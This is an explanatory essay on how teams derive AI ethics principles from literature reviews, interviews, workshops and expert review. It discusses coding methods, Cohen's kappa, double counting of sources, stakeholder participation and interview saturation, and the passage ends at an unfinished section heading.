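# Deriving AI ethics principles from literature, interviews, workshops and expert review: methods and limits

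## What does it mean to derive ethics principles for AI from sources and stakeholders?

Ethics principles for artificial intelligence (AI) are general statements of what an AI system, or the people who build and use it, ought to do or respect, such as "AI systems should treat people fairly". Since the middle of the 2010s, governments, companies, universities, professional bodies and charities have published several hundred lists of them. A small committee can write such a list quickly from its own convictions. Other teams take longer because they read what earlier bodies have published, interview people who work with the technology or live with its effects, hold workshops on what could go wrong, and ask experts to criticise the draft. A team that calls its principles "derived" claims that a reader could trace each of them back to a document, a remark or an argument.

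Deriving ethics principles is less strict than deriving a result in mathematics, where anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Thirty nurses might tell an interviewer that they no longer check a diagnostic system's recommendations because checking takes too long. That is a fact about a hospital. To get from it to a principle of human oversight, someone has to judge that unchecked recommendations are dangerous and that the remedy is more checking rather than, say, a better system or a lighter workload. The methods supply material for such judgements and, at their best, a record of them.

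### Values, principles and requirements

People in the field often use one word for different kinds of things. Palladino, in *The AI ethical network and its implementation*, sorts the contents of AI ethics documents into three levels. Values are states of society that people want to reach with AI or protect from it, such as dignity or societal wellbeing. Principles are rules for how AI systems should work to serve those values. Requirements are the conditions a system must meet to put a principle into effect. Palladino ties principles to the system itself, but many published lists also address developers and operators, and the word "principle" ordinarily covers both.

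When a bank uses an AI system to decide on loan applications, one value at stake is personal autonomy. People should be able to run their own lives, which is hard if they don't know why the bank turned them down. Transparency is a principle that serves this value. An explainability requirement might then be that the bank sends every unsuccessful applicant a letter naming the three factors that counted most against the application. An auditor can check whether the letters went out and whether they name the right factors, which is a more definite task than checking whether the bank is transparent.

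Most of the disagreement is over requirements. Palladino found the principle of transparency in 88.5% of the documents and the requirement of explainability in 82%, but a requirement of access to data and code in only 13.1%. Two organisations can therefore endorse the same principle and want different things from the bank. Requirements can also be alternatives to one another. For example, a developer can protect privacy either by collecting less data or by anonymising the data. A team that stops at principles leaves much of the ethical decision to whoever later writes the requirements.

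### The four methods

A literature review collects the norms that other bodies have written down. Interviews collect the experience of people who build a system, use it or are affected by it. In a risk assessment workshop, participants list possible harms and weigh how likely and how severe each would be. Expert reviewers test the draft for gaps, overlaps and wording that nobody could apply. Each statement remains a candidate principle until the last stage ends, and the team may still change it, merge it with another or drop it.

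Projects combine these methods in different proportions. The Montréal Declaration, a set of principles from 2018, relied mainly on public consultation. A project that only reviews documents draws on sources but consults no stakeholders of its own.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

A stakeholder is anyone who can affect an AI system or be affected by it, including people who never use it. In the bank's case, stakeholders include the engineers, the loan officers, the applicants and their children. Narrower definitions are common. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, quote an international engineering standard that defines a stakeholder as a person or organisation with "a right, share, claim, or interest in a system". They separate internal stakeholders, such as engineers, lawyers and managers, from external ones, such as users, at-risk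 groups and independent auditors. *Engaging stakeholders, shaping AI ethics*, a study of the language in corporate ethics statements, uses a scheme from business scholarship that ranks groups by their involvement in a firm's operations and their importance to its survival. It treats customers as primary stakeholders and the public as secondary ones, so a person who is harmed by the system but buys nothing from the firm is secondary.

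Some scholars object to the word "stakeholder". *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) acknowledges critics who trace it to violent and extractive colonial settings, though no other term has replaced it.

Bernd Stahl gives one reason to involve stakeholders in *AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing*. He argues that disputes about AI often follow older disagreements in society, such as those over fair distribution or what a state may demand of its citizens, and that technical and ethical experts cannot settle these alone. In 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, Kallina and colleagues found five expected benefits of involving stakeholders: a shift in decision power, a better grasp of the setting in which a system operates, earlier warning of risks, more understanding and trust, and public scrutiny.

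A dozen well-chosen interviews may provide much of the knowledge needed to understand a setting and spot risks. But interviews don't necessarily shift power, because an interviewee can be extremely informative and still have no say in the result.

### Informing, consulting and sharing decisions

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) uses the International Association for Public Participation's five-step scale of public participation: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Organisers inform the public by giving it balanced information, and consult it by asking for feedback on an analysis, on alternatives or on a decision. They involve the public by working with it throughout the process, and collaborate by making it a partner in working out the alternatives. When they empower the public, it makes the final decision and the organisers promise, "We will implement what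 you decide."

Three levels of participation matter most for lists of principles. Organisers inform people when they publish a draft and explain it. They consult when they collect views but keep the decision for themselves. They share the decision when participants can add or remove a principle and the organisers have to accept the change. On this scale, an ordinary research interview is consultation, however long and sympathetic, because the research team decides afterwards how to interpret and use the transcript. A workshop is also consultation if its organisers write up the results alone.

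Consultation can also involve few people and have little influence. Aaronson and Moreno examined three governments' calls for comment on AI policy. Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Colombia's call concerned a roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI, and 42 of the comments came from academia and three from civil society organisations. None of the three governments advertised its call widely, and the researchers saw little sign that officials acted on the comments. The calls concerned government policy, which is broader than a list of principles, but a project team that posts a draft online and waits for comments uses the same method.

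Critics use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that gain credibility from involving the public but give it no influence. The worry is older than AI. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) draws on Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which separates token consultation from delegated power, and on the political scientist Archon Fung, who asks who takes part, how they deliberate and what authority they hold.

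### How the lists multiplied

Most published lists of AI ethics principles are recent. A 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) covers 112 documents from 25 countries, all dating from January 2016 to July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies issued 54 of these, non-governmental organisations 32 and private firms 26. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) covers 436 documents, selected from 730.

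These totals do not show growth over time, because each team set its own rules for what to include. Gornet and colleagues kept only final texts in English that prescribe how AI ought to be, and left out binding law and technical standards. They also considered only documents that an earlier survey or repository had picked up, so the full number must be higher.

Early surveys mostly asked what the lists contained, and they repeatedly found the same few themes. Researchers were slower to examine how the lists were made. Gornet and colleagues record three standing complaints about the documents, which are that they are opaque, present Western views as universal, and hide real disagreement behind words like "transparency". They add that choices about the direction of society were being made largely outside democratic institutions, which gives citizens a reason to ask who was making them. Schiff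 and colleagues raise the possibility that firms used some corporate documents to promote self-regulation and keep public oversight away. In medicine, according to *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study with patients, most guideline writers had left patients out or brought them in late, usually through patient organisations.

### What 47 documents disclosed about their making

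Bélisle-Pipon, Monteferrante and colleagues (2023) quantified the opacity of AI ethics guidance in *Artificial intelligence ethics has a black box problem*. The title applies to the guidance a criticism usually made of AI systems whose workings nobody can inspect. They did a content analysis of 47 of the major guidance documents, reading each against a fixed set of categories and recording what they found. Two of them read all 47, and two more helped resolve differences of interpretation. They recorded what kind of body had issued each document, what information was available about its method, whether stakeholders had taken part, and how complete the guidance was. If only an internal committee had drafted a document, they recorded no stakeholder engagement, even if the issuing body brought several kinds of organisation together.

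They found some form of stakeholder engagement in 38% of the documents, about 18 of the 47, and citizen participation in 9%, or four documents. The abstract also reads "most do not report their methodology for developing normative insights (15%)". Since 15% cannot be most, the figure probably refers to the seven documents that did explain how they arrived at their norms. On that reading, the other forty give readers very little information about why they included privacy, for example, and left out something else.

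Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues also found that the documents with stakeholder engagement offered guidance that was more comprehensive and easier to apply. Private firms were the least likely to have engaged stakeholders.

The comparison cannot establish that engagement improves guidance, though it may well do so. Nobody randomly assigned organisations to consult or not, and an organisation with the money and patience to consult probably has enough of both to draft thoroughly too. The researchers could also count only the engagement they found on record. A body that writes at length has more room both to describe its process and to cover more topics, so some of the link could come from length alone.

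The closest comparable count found a similar pattern and has the same weakness. Schiff and colleagues studied documents from a slightly earlier period and graded each one as closed (written by a single organisation or small committee), semi-open, or participatory (many people or several organisations contributed, for example through workshops or public comment). About half of the public-sector documents were participatory and another quarter were semi-open, while about three-quarters of the private ones were closed. Out of 25 ethical topics, public bodies covered 16.6 on average, NGOs 15.5 and firms 12. Across the whole collection, documents written with less participation tended to cover fewer topics in less depth, though Schiff and colleagues call this correlation inconclusive. The firms' documents were also much shorter, averaging 14 pages against 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs.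 The number of topics a document covers also doesn't show whether it handles them well.

Better evidence would be a draft from before the consultation, the text from after it, and a record of which comments led to which changes, all from the same project.

More recently, Mushkani catalogued 131 AI projects in which outsiders had a documented way to influence decisions, but these are systems, not guidance documents. *The urban right to AI* (2026) rates a selection of guidelines on how well their contents fit with participation, and finds that many endorse it without setting enforceable roles or checkpoints. These ratings don't show how the guidelines themselves were developed. The 38% figure is best read as describing the first wave of guidance, up to about 2020.

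### What to ask of any list

Readers of a new list of principles can start by asking who took part and which groups were missing, which a count of participants doesn't show. Teams using a template in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) list the groups a system is most likely to affect and the groups with the most and the least power, so that they can see who is missing. Groups can be missing for mundane reasons. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* describes 30-day consultations for which civil society groups have to volunteer their expertise while companies send dedicated policy staff.

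Mushkani counts a project as participatory only if outside input could shape a decision at some point, and the same test works for a list of principles. The developer toolkit in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* includes a question that organisers could usefully answer in print: "In what ways will the participation process allow for disagreement?" If organisers cannot name one principle that an objection changed or removed, the participants were probably heard but had no influence on the list.

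The hardest question is why the resulting principles should bind anyone. Participants who agreed to them have at least committed to following them, but a hospital in another country has not, and neither has a participant who argued against a principle and lost. If the people who issued the principles want either to follow them, they need to offer a reason that does not depend on having agreed.

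## What can a literature review supply?

A literature review gives a team its first candidate principles. The team searches for documents, decides which ones qualify, labels the passages that prescribe how AI should work or how people should use it, groups similar labels and names each group. The team's choices at each step can change the resulting list of principles.

### From web searches to eleven principles

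Many later reviews build on Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who examined whether issuers of AI ethics guidelines around the world were converging on the same principles. No single database held these guidelines, so they combined several searches and found 84 documents. Four web pages that list such documents yielded 27 after the team removed duplicates. Six search phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 28 more from the first 200 Google results for each. The references in those documents led to another 17, and the team added 12 later finds before it stopped looking on 23 April 2019.

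To qualify, a document had to concern AI, come from an institution and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers spoke. They left out legislation, official standards, books and academic articles.

One researcher then went through all the documents and attached codes, which are short labels used to group similar passages. Of the 3,457 codes, 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these into thirteen categories, drawing on the ethics literature, and merged two of the categories into others because their meanings were so close. The remaining eleven became the principles.

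| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Wordings grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure, showing |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | fairness, equality, inclusion, non-discrimination, diversity, redress and others |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, harm, precaution and others |
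| Responsibility | 60 | responsibility, accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | privacy, personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | benefits, well-being, peace, common good and others |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | freedom, consent, choice, empowerment and others |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | sustainability, environment, energy, resources |
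| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | solidarity, social security, cohesion |

### How grouping makes the count

A document counts towards transparency if it contains any of eight wordings, but towards trust only if it contains one specific wording. A principle with more wordings will match more documents than one with fewer, even if nobody considers it more important.

How a literature review groups principles can change which one ranks first. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines and counted transparency and explainability separately. Transparency appears in 15 of the guidelines and explainability in 10, while privacy, accountability and fairness appear in 17 each. Three of the guidelines cover explainability but not transparency, so merging the two, as Jobin and colleagues later did in their own review, would raise transparency's count to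 18 and put it first.

Sustainability shows the same effect. Hagendorff counts it together with the common good and well-being, and the combined theme appears in 15 of 21 guidelines. Jobin and colleagues count it separately and find it in 14 of 84.

The length of the final list is just as flexible. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reviews. One reduced six documents to five principles, another found 22 principles in 22 documents, and a third found 17 in 200. The four principles in a review of 47 guidelines were chosen before the review began. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, who reviewed 93 studies of AI auditing, added sustainability, dignity and solidarity for completeness, although none of the studies explicitly mentioned them. Those are the last three principles on Jobin and colleagues' list.

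### Checking whether coders agree

Many teams have two people code the same passages separately and then compare the results. Suppose two coders judge 100 passages, deciding for each whether it concerns fairness, and agree on 80. Some of that agreement is luck. If each of them had said yes to half the passages at random, they would still have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that gives credit only for agreement beyond chance. It divides the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

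kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders did no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. If two coders each apply "solidarity" to five passages in 100, they will agree by chance on about 90, mostly because both leave the label off. Agreement on 94 passages then gives a kappa of only about 0.37.

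Jobin and colleagues checked their categories through discussion and against the ethics literature, and reported no kappa. A high kappa would have shown that two people could apply the scheme in the same way, but not that explainability belongs under transparency, since coders can apply a bad rule consistently.

### Korea's 2026 update

South Korea's government used a literature review to develop its 2020 AI principles. It collected 15 candidates from 25 earlier studies, and a group of experts cut them to ten. In *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, Lee (2026) set out to update these ten. Five researchers mapped 37 sources from 2016 to 2025 onto 17 principles. Four were professors of management information systems, and the fifth worked at a national institute for broadcasting and telecommunications policy. Over three rounds of discussion, they first grouped the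 codes, using Jobin and colleagues' groups as a reference, then counted the codes under each principle, and finally discussed their remaining differences until they agreed.

Lee then compared how often the sources mentioned each principle before and after 2020, and proposed going from 10 principles to 14 by adding wellbeing, robustness, controllability and sustainability. (The paper's conclusion lists responsibility in place of robustness, but accountability is already among the ten.)

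The paper also reports an online survey of 144 practitioners, mostly in their mid to late twenties and working at small and medium-sized firms. They rated how important each of the ten existing principles is and how well current AI systems meet it, and importance scored higher than performance for all ten. Lee did not ask them about the four additions, so the case for those rests on the literature and Lee's own arguments. The survey also went only to people who plan and develop AI systems, so it offers no evidence of what matters to the people those systems affect.

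### Counting the same document several times

Lee's 37 sources include both original lists of principles and reviews of such lists, and the two overlap heavily. One of the 37 is Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 documents, and at least nine of the original lists are also among those 84.

The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, are the clearest case. They have two entries with the same web address, one dated 2017 and one dated 2025. They also enter through the reviews by Jobin and colleagues and by Hagendorff, and through *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019), which compares six lists. Three more of Lee's sources use those reviews' categories. One of these, Ryan and Stahl's *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, part of the SHERPA project, reuses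 82 of Jobin and colleagues' guidelines and adds nine. Altogether, at least eight of the 37 entries draw on the Asilomar list directly or indirectly.

The duplicate entry also happens to test how consistently the researchers coded documents. They found data management but not safety in the 2017 entry for the Asilomar principles, and the reverse in the 2025 entry.

Double counting affects sustainability, one of the four proposed additions to Korea's principles. Lee reports that sustainability rose from 3 of 183 mentions before 2020 (1.6%) to 6 of 140 afterwards (4.3%). But the later period includes the published version of Hagendorff's review, which appeared in 2020 and covers guidelines from 2016 to 2019. Lee's mapping gives that paper 30 codes, three of them for sustainability. If those 30 codes move to the earlier period, sustainability has about 2.8% of mentions before 2020 and 2.7% after,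 and the rise disappears. The trend therefore doesn't support adding sustainability, though there may be other excellent reasons to add it.

Other reviews have the same problem as Lee's. The reviews by Hagendorff and by Jobin and colleagues both include *AI4People*, the framework by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), although Hagendorff's table describes it as a meta-analysis of other principles. Effy Vayena co-authored both *AI4People* and Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 documents. A team can avoid most double counting by going back to the original lists, entering each one once, and using earlier reviews only to find them.

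### Copying between documents

Even if a review includes only original documents, they may not be independent of each other. Floridi and Cowls report that AI4People, a European forum, used their five-principle framework in its recommendations to the European Commission. The Commission's expert group on AI then "largely adopted" the framework, and the group's guidelines influenced the AI recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which reached 42 countries. The paper discloses that Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the Commission's group.

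There is nothing wrong with borrowing good ideas, but a reviewer who finds the same principles in the AI4People, Commission and OECD documents may mistake one line of influence for three separate confirmations. Papademas and colleagues note that the leading principles in their ten reviews closely match the Commission group's seven requirements. Some agreement was likely, since at least two of those reviews had included the group's guidelines among their documents.

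### Does frequency show importance?

Lee treats the most frequently mentioned principles as universal priorities that policymakers can turn to when principles conflict. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) drew nearly the opposite lesson from their own count of the literature on AI in hospitals. They screened 4,770 records and kept 673 studies that touched on at least one of the six AI principles of the World Health Organization (WHO). Their count is more informative than most because they distinguished brief mentions from in-depth treatment, such as extended ethical reasoning or a method built into the study.

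Ihaddouchen and colleagues found 333 studies that discussed inclusiveness and equity in depth, 304 that did so for transparency and explainability, 283 for autonomy, 193 for responsibility and accountability, 177 for well-being and safety, and 39, or 6%, for responsiveness and sustainability. They call the lack of attention to sustainability concerning, given how much energy AI uses, and suggest that people see the topic as remote from patient care and that reporting standards rarely cover it. Jobin and colleagues likewise describe dignity, solidarity and sustainability as critical but underrepresented.

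A reader can infer importance from a high count, or neglect from a low one, only with some other reason to think that the principle matters. Lee also relies on such reasons. Lee proposes adding wellbeing and controllability, which were mentioned more after 2020, but also robustness, which fell from 8.7% of mentions to 5.7%. Lee includes robustness partly because it ranks seventh overall and partly because of Korea's ambitions in AI.

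How often a theme appears in the literature depends on more than its importance. Hagendorff observes that the themes mentioned most often, such as privacy and fairness, are ones for which engineers have or can develop technical fixes. The hidden burdens of AI, such as labelling work and energy use, appear in only one of the 21 guidelines. Each document also counts once regardless of length, so Microsoft's 75-word list counts as much as a 108,092-word treatise from the engineering body IEEE. In the hospital studies, safety probably ranks low because clinical trials and regulators already deal with it, not because doctors care less about it than about explainability.

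The hospital figures also have weaknesses. Reviews make up 44% of the 673 papers, so double counting is possible here too. The two reviewers agreed on 96% of the decisions about full texts, but since they accepted 673 of 742, chance would have produced agreement on about 83%. The implied kappa of roughly 0.76 is respectable, but it covers only which papers to include. Ihaddouchen and colleagues give no agreement figure for the harder judgement of whether a discussion was in depth, on which the number 39 depends. They also fixed the six headings in advance, so they could measure how much attention each one gets but could not discover new ones.

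Counts also lag behind events. Hagendorff found no discussion of existential threats from AI in any of the 21 guidelines. Lee opens with several warnings that AI could destroy humanity, but the 17 principles that follow come from older lists, and the most specific ones on this subject are safety, controllability and a ban on military abuse.

### Languages and regions

Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, 34 came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and none came from an African or South American country. Ihaddouchen and colleagues reviewed only English-language studies, 83% of which had a first author in a high-income country. Of the eight healthcare guidelines examined in *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, six came from high-income countries and two from intergovernmental bodies.

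A literature review that leaves out a language can miss a principle. Kakao, a Korean technology company, published an ethics charter for algorithms in 2018. The charter is absent from Jobin and colleagues' collection but present in Lee's, where one of its codes is the protection of children and adolescents. Yet children are not named in any of Jobin and colleagues' eleven principles or Lee's 17, so Lee's review found the concern but lost it when grouping codes into principles.

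Reading more widely may barely change which principles top the list. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), by a team based mainly in Brazil, reviewed 200 guidelines, and its leading principles resemble those of the 2019 review. This could reflect real convergence, or the same few documents circulating everywhere. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic writing, offers some evidence of circulation. Among the 110 publications that referred to guidelines, 40 cited the European Commission group's text, 21 cited the Chinese government's own governance principles, and 37 cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. Counting published documents is a poor way to find out whether people in different regions hold different values.

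### The same word with different meanings

Coders can agree that two documents mention transparency even when the documents require different things, as in the loan example. Jobin and colleagues found that calls for transparency included disclosing source code, the use of data, the limits of a system, and investments in AI.

The other principles vary as much. In the documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, the beneficiaries of AI are sometimes a company's customers, sometimes humanity, and sometimes all sentient creatures. Many documents promote trust in AI, while one warns against trusting it too much. Some of the demands also conflict. Collecting larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

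Floridi and Cowls acknowledge the same difficulty in their six lists. Under autonomy, they place both the Montréal Declaration's aim of promoting the autonomy of all human beings and a House of Lords committee's statement that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. A developer could meet the committee's limit on machines without advancing the Declaration's aim of more freedom for people, for example by building a system that never deceives anyone but leaves its users no choices.

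A review can show these differences if the team records what each document demands, and of whom, next to the name of the principle. This takes much longer than marking which principles each document mentions, and the results are harder to fit into a table.

### The case for starting with a review

Floridi and Cowls give a good reason to start from existing lists of principles despite these problems. A list written from scratch could repeat work that others have already done, or differ for no clear reason, which would add to the confusion and let organisations choose whichever list suits them. A team that skips the literature will also probably spend its first interviews and workshops rediscovering privacy and fairness. Starting with a list of candidates lets the team ask participants what those words should mean in their own setting and what the list has missed.

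A review can also reveal principles that an existing framework lacks. Floridi and Cowls sorted 47 principles under the four that are standard in medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Demands to understand how AI systems work and to know who is responsible for them did not fit, so they added a fifth principle, explicability. Passages that fit no existing group may be the most useful product of a review, but a ranking by frequency will usually put them at the bottom.

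A literature review can supply a starting point for AI ethics principles. Ryan and Stahl compiled the guidance in 91 sets of guidelines, but they say they do not endorse all of it, and they leave its ethical justification outside the scope of their paper.

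## What do interviews add?

Published lists of principles rarely describe what happens when people work under them. Interviews can provide that information. For example, an interviewer can ask a nurse what happened the last time she disagreed with an AI system, and can follow up if the answer is vague.

### Whom to ask, and what

Most teams use purposive sampling, which means choosing people for their experience rather than at random. A team studying hospital AI might look for nurses on night shifts, a doctor who refuses to use the system and a patient whose case it got wrong. Teams often add snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. This helps them reach people in a small or closed field, but interviewees mostly suggest people they know.

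Interviews are usually semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer asks everyone the same main questions from a guide and can follow up on anything they say. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) describes the guide used with scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Interviewees began with the three or four ethics principles most relevant to their work. For each one, the interviewers asked how it had come up, what the interviewee had done about it and which tools would have helped. They also asked about ethical issues the principles did not cover.

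### From a remark to a candidate principle

Suppose a night nurse uses a system that scores each patient's risk of sudden deterioration, and tells an interviewer: "It said he was fine. I didn't think so, but you can't wake a consultant over a bad feeling once there's a number on the screen."

The team transcribes the recording and removes any names. A researcher then attaches codes to the passage, perhaps "doubts the score", "a hunch no longer counts as a reason" and "calling a doctor has a downside". After coding the other transcripts, the researcher looks for related codes. Perhaps a radiographer complains of having to write a paragraph every time she overrules the software, and a junior doctor admits to copying its scores into the notes to avoid questions. One theme that covers all three accounts is that only people who disagree with the system have to justify themselves.

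The team makes the ethical judgement when it turns this theme into a candidate principle, such as "Staff should be able to act on their own judgement without first having to prove the system wrong." The nurse's remark could also have led to a principle that a system should report how uncertain its scores are.

### Open coding and fixed lists

The researcher in this example made up the codes while reading, which is called open or inductive coding. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), a study of interviews in which an AI system suggests follow-up questions, provides a real case. It grouped comments about divided attention, nonverbal cues and the interviewee's comfort under "respect and rapport". None of the eleven principles in Jobin and colleagues' review has that name.

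The alternative is to start with a list of headings and put each passage under the one that fits best. This is faster and makes studies easier to compare, but it can lose detail in what people said. Under the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, the nurse's remark would probably go under accountability, which includes human oversight. The hospital could reply that it has human oversight, since a nurse was watching the screen. The observation about who has to justify themselves might be kept as a sub-theme or lost.

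### Eight principles and 21 interviews

*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used those eight principles as its themes and drew on the same 21 CSIRO interviews as Sanderson and colleagues. Each interviewee received a summary of the principles beforehand. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17, but human-centred values in only three.

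Interviews work well for finding out how people put principles into practice. One interviewee's team had protected privacy by checking its data by hand to make sure "there was not a single frame with a person in it". Another interviewee saw explainability as something to drop once a system has been shown to work most of the time. Lu and colleagues concluded that developers tended to assess ethical risks once and then forget about them, even though some AI systems keep learning after release. A literature review would have been unlikely to reveal any of this.

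The same design is poorly suited to finding a ninth principle. Interviewees arrived with the official vocabulary, the questions started from it, and the researchers attached each idea to the most relevant of the eight principles. People could raise something new when asked about other issues, but the analysis had no separate heading for it. (Lu and colleagues also sorted the material openly, but into topics in software development.)

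One interviewee may have come close to identifying a ninth principle. This person said that work with Indigenous communities' data raises questions about "whose country it is", and about whether places are sacred or reserved for one gender. Sanderson and colleagues report the remark under privacy and security, but a community's authority over knowledge of its land is different from an individual's privacy, and it can be at stake even when a dataset contains no personal information. Whether this authority deserves its own principle is debatable, but open coding would have made the team more likely to consider the question.

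The counts may also understate how many people care about a principle. The interviews began with three or four principles and ran for a median of 37 minutes, so they covered an average of only 4.7 of the eight. The 18 people who didn't discuss human-centred values may care about human rights but have had more to say about safety.

### Why practitioners choose as they do

In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) set out to explain the results of a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which found that AI practitioners and the US public prioritise different values. One question was about a film-streaming company that could improve its recommendations by collecting more sensitive data. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "definitely performance" to "definitely privacy", and gave no reasons.

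Roberts and Zarrin interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. The 30-minute interviews covered three scenarios, each of which became more troubling in stages. In one, an agent assigns jobs to field workers and gives some more work than others. Employers then start using its recommendations when deciding on bonuses and promotions. Later the agent turns out to favour men, younger workers and people without children. At each stage the interviewer asked whether the interviewee's answer had changed, and why.

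Most interviewees rarely used the 12 values, such as fairness and privacy, that Roberts and Zarrin expected them to reason from, even though the script mentioned that the scenarios touched on 12 values. Roberts and Zarrin found that most people instead relied mainly on one of three frameworks throughout. People using the customer-centric framework reasoned from the law, the business and the customer's right to decide. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" People using the design-centric framework looked for safeguards in the design, such as a person who makes the final decision. Those using the ethics-centric framework appealed to morality beyond law and company policy, as in "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

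A ranking survey could not have shown the reasons behind practitioners' answers. Two practitioners might both answer "probably privacy", one because a scandal would drive customers away and the other because people have a right to be left alone. They would disagree once customers stopped caring about privacy. A ranking would also have missed the engineer's argument, made in the question about OneNote, that responsibility lies with the user and not the toolmaker. That argument matters to a team writing principles because the team has to decide whom they bind.

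I would trust the quotations more than the three categories.

A single researcher appears to have done the coding, and the paper recommends that later studies use more than one. The paper quotes an engineering manager as an example of design-centric reasoning but later describes the same person as consistently customer-focused. Eleven interviews are enough to show that people reason in these ways, but too few to estimate how many do.

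### Professionals who fight trafficking

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 professionals from law enforcement, business, research and survivor support who were involved with AI systems for combating human trafficking. They found six through professional connections, three through desk research and five through referrals.

The interviewees broadly agreed that exploitation should end, but they understood privacy very differently. One participant, N, described a chatbot that N's organisation built for people who may be victims. The organisation assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, collects no IP addresses and includes a quick-exit button. Another participant, E, who investigates trafficking online, wanted to gather and connect as much data as possible and saw strict data protection as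 a hindrance to the cause.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace such differences to four "moral economies", or shared ideas of what good work is. These centre on the safety of affected people, the detection of hidden exploitation, commercial risk, and the fair representation of people in data. They also seem to influence what people notice. When asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, an investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Interviewers can ask follow-up questions and learn from a failure to answer them, which researchers cannot do in a literature review.

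The anti-trafficking researchers acknowledge that they interviewed no survivors, exploited workers or other affected people. That suits a study of how professionals make decisions, but it can't tell a team which principles survivors would want. The CSIRO, AI agent and anti-trafficking studies interviewed 46 people in total, all about their professional work. A technology developer in the anti-trafficking study argued that the ethics of a tool are up to whoever applies it, but people affected by such tools might well disagree.

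### When to stop

Many teams stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new codes. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, summarise an influential test in which researchers analysed 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa and found 92% of the themes within the first 12. Later authors have often cited 12 as a rule, but the original researchers noted that their participants were fairly similar and their questions focused, as *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* points out. Another study needed 20 to 40 interviews to find themes shared across several sites.

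The 92% is also a share of the codes found in 60 interviews, not of everything there was to find. Any finished set of interviews reaches 100% of its own codes by the last one. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, re-examined five health studies with 30 to 70 interviews each. It took 15 to 23 interviews to reach 90% of the codes, but new codes kept appearing until the last interview or close to it.

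Guest and colleagues propose a rule that a team can use while interviewing to decide when to stop. If the first six interviews yield 40 themes and the next three add two, the share of new information is 2/40, or 5%, which is low enough to stop under the looser of their two thresholds. The stricter threshold requires no new themes.

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke object to the idea behind such rules. *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems* argues that researchers create themes rather than find them already present in the data. *To saturate or not to saturate?* adds that a new reading of the same transcripts can always produce new meanings, so the analysis has no natural end point. Braun and Clarke also suspect that researchers often claim saturation afterwards to justify a number of interviews they chose for practical reasons.

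The sharpest criticism is that saturation becomes almost inevitable when the interview questions double as the themes. Lu and colleagues stopped when they judged that they had reached saturation, but with eight fixed themes, no number of interviews could have added a ninth. Squire and colleagues likewise found that studies with mostly ready-made codes and more structured interview guides reached saturation sooner. The term also has several meanings, and *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes four approaches to it. A team that reports saturation should therefore say what stopped appearing, and over how many interviews.

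### The chance of hearing a rare concern

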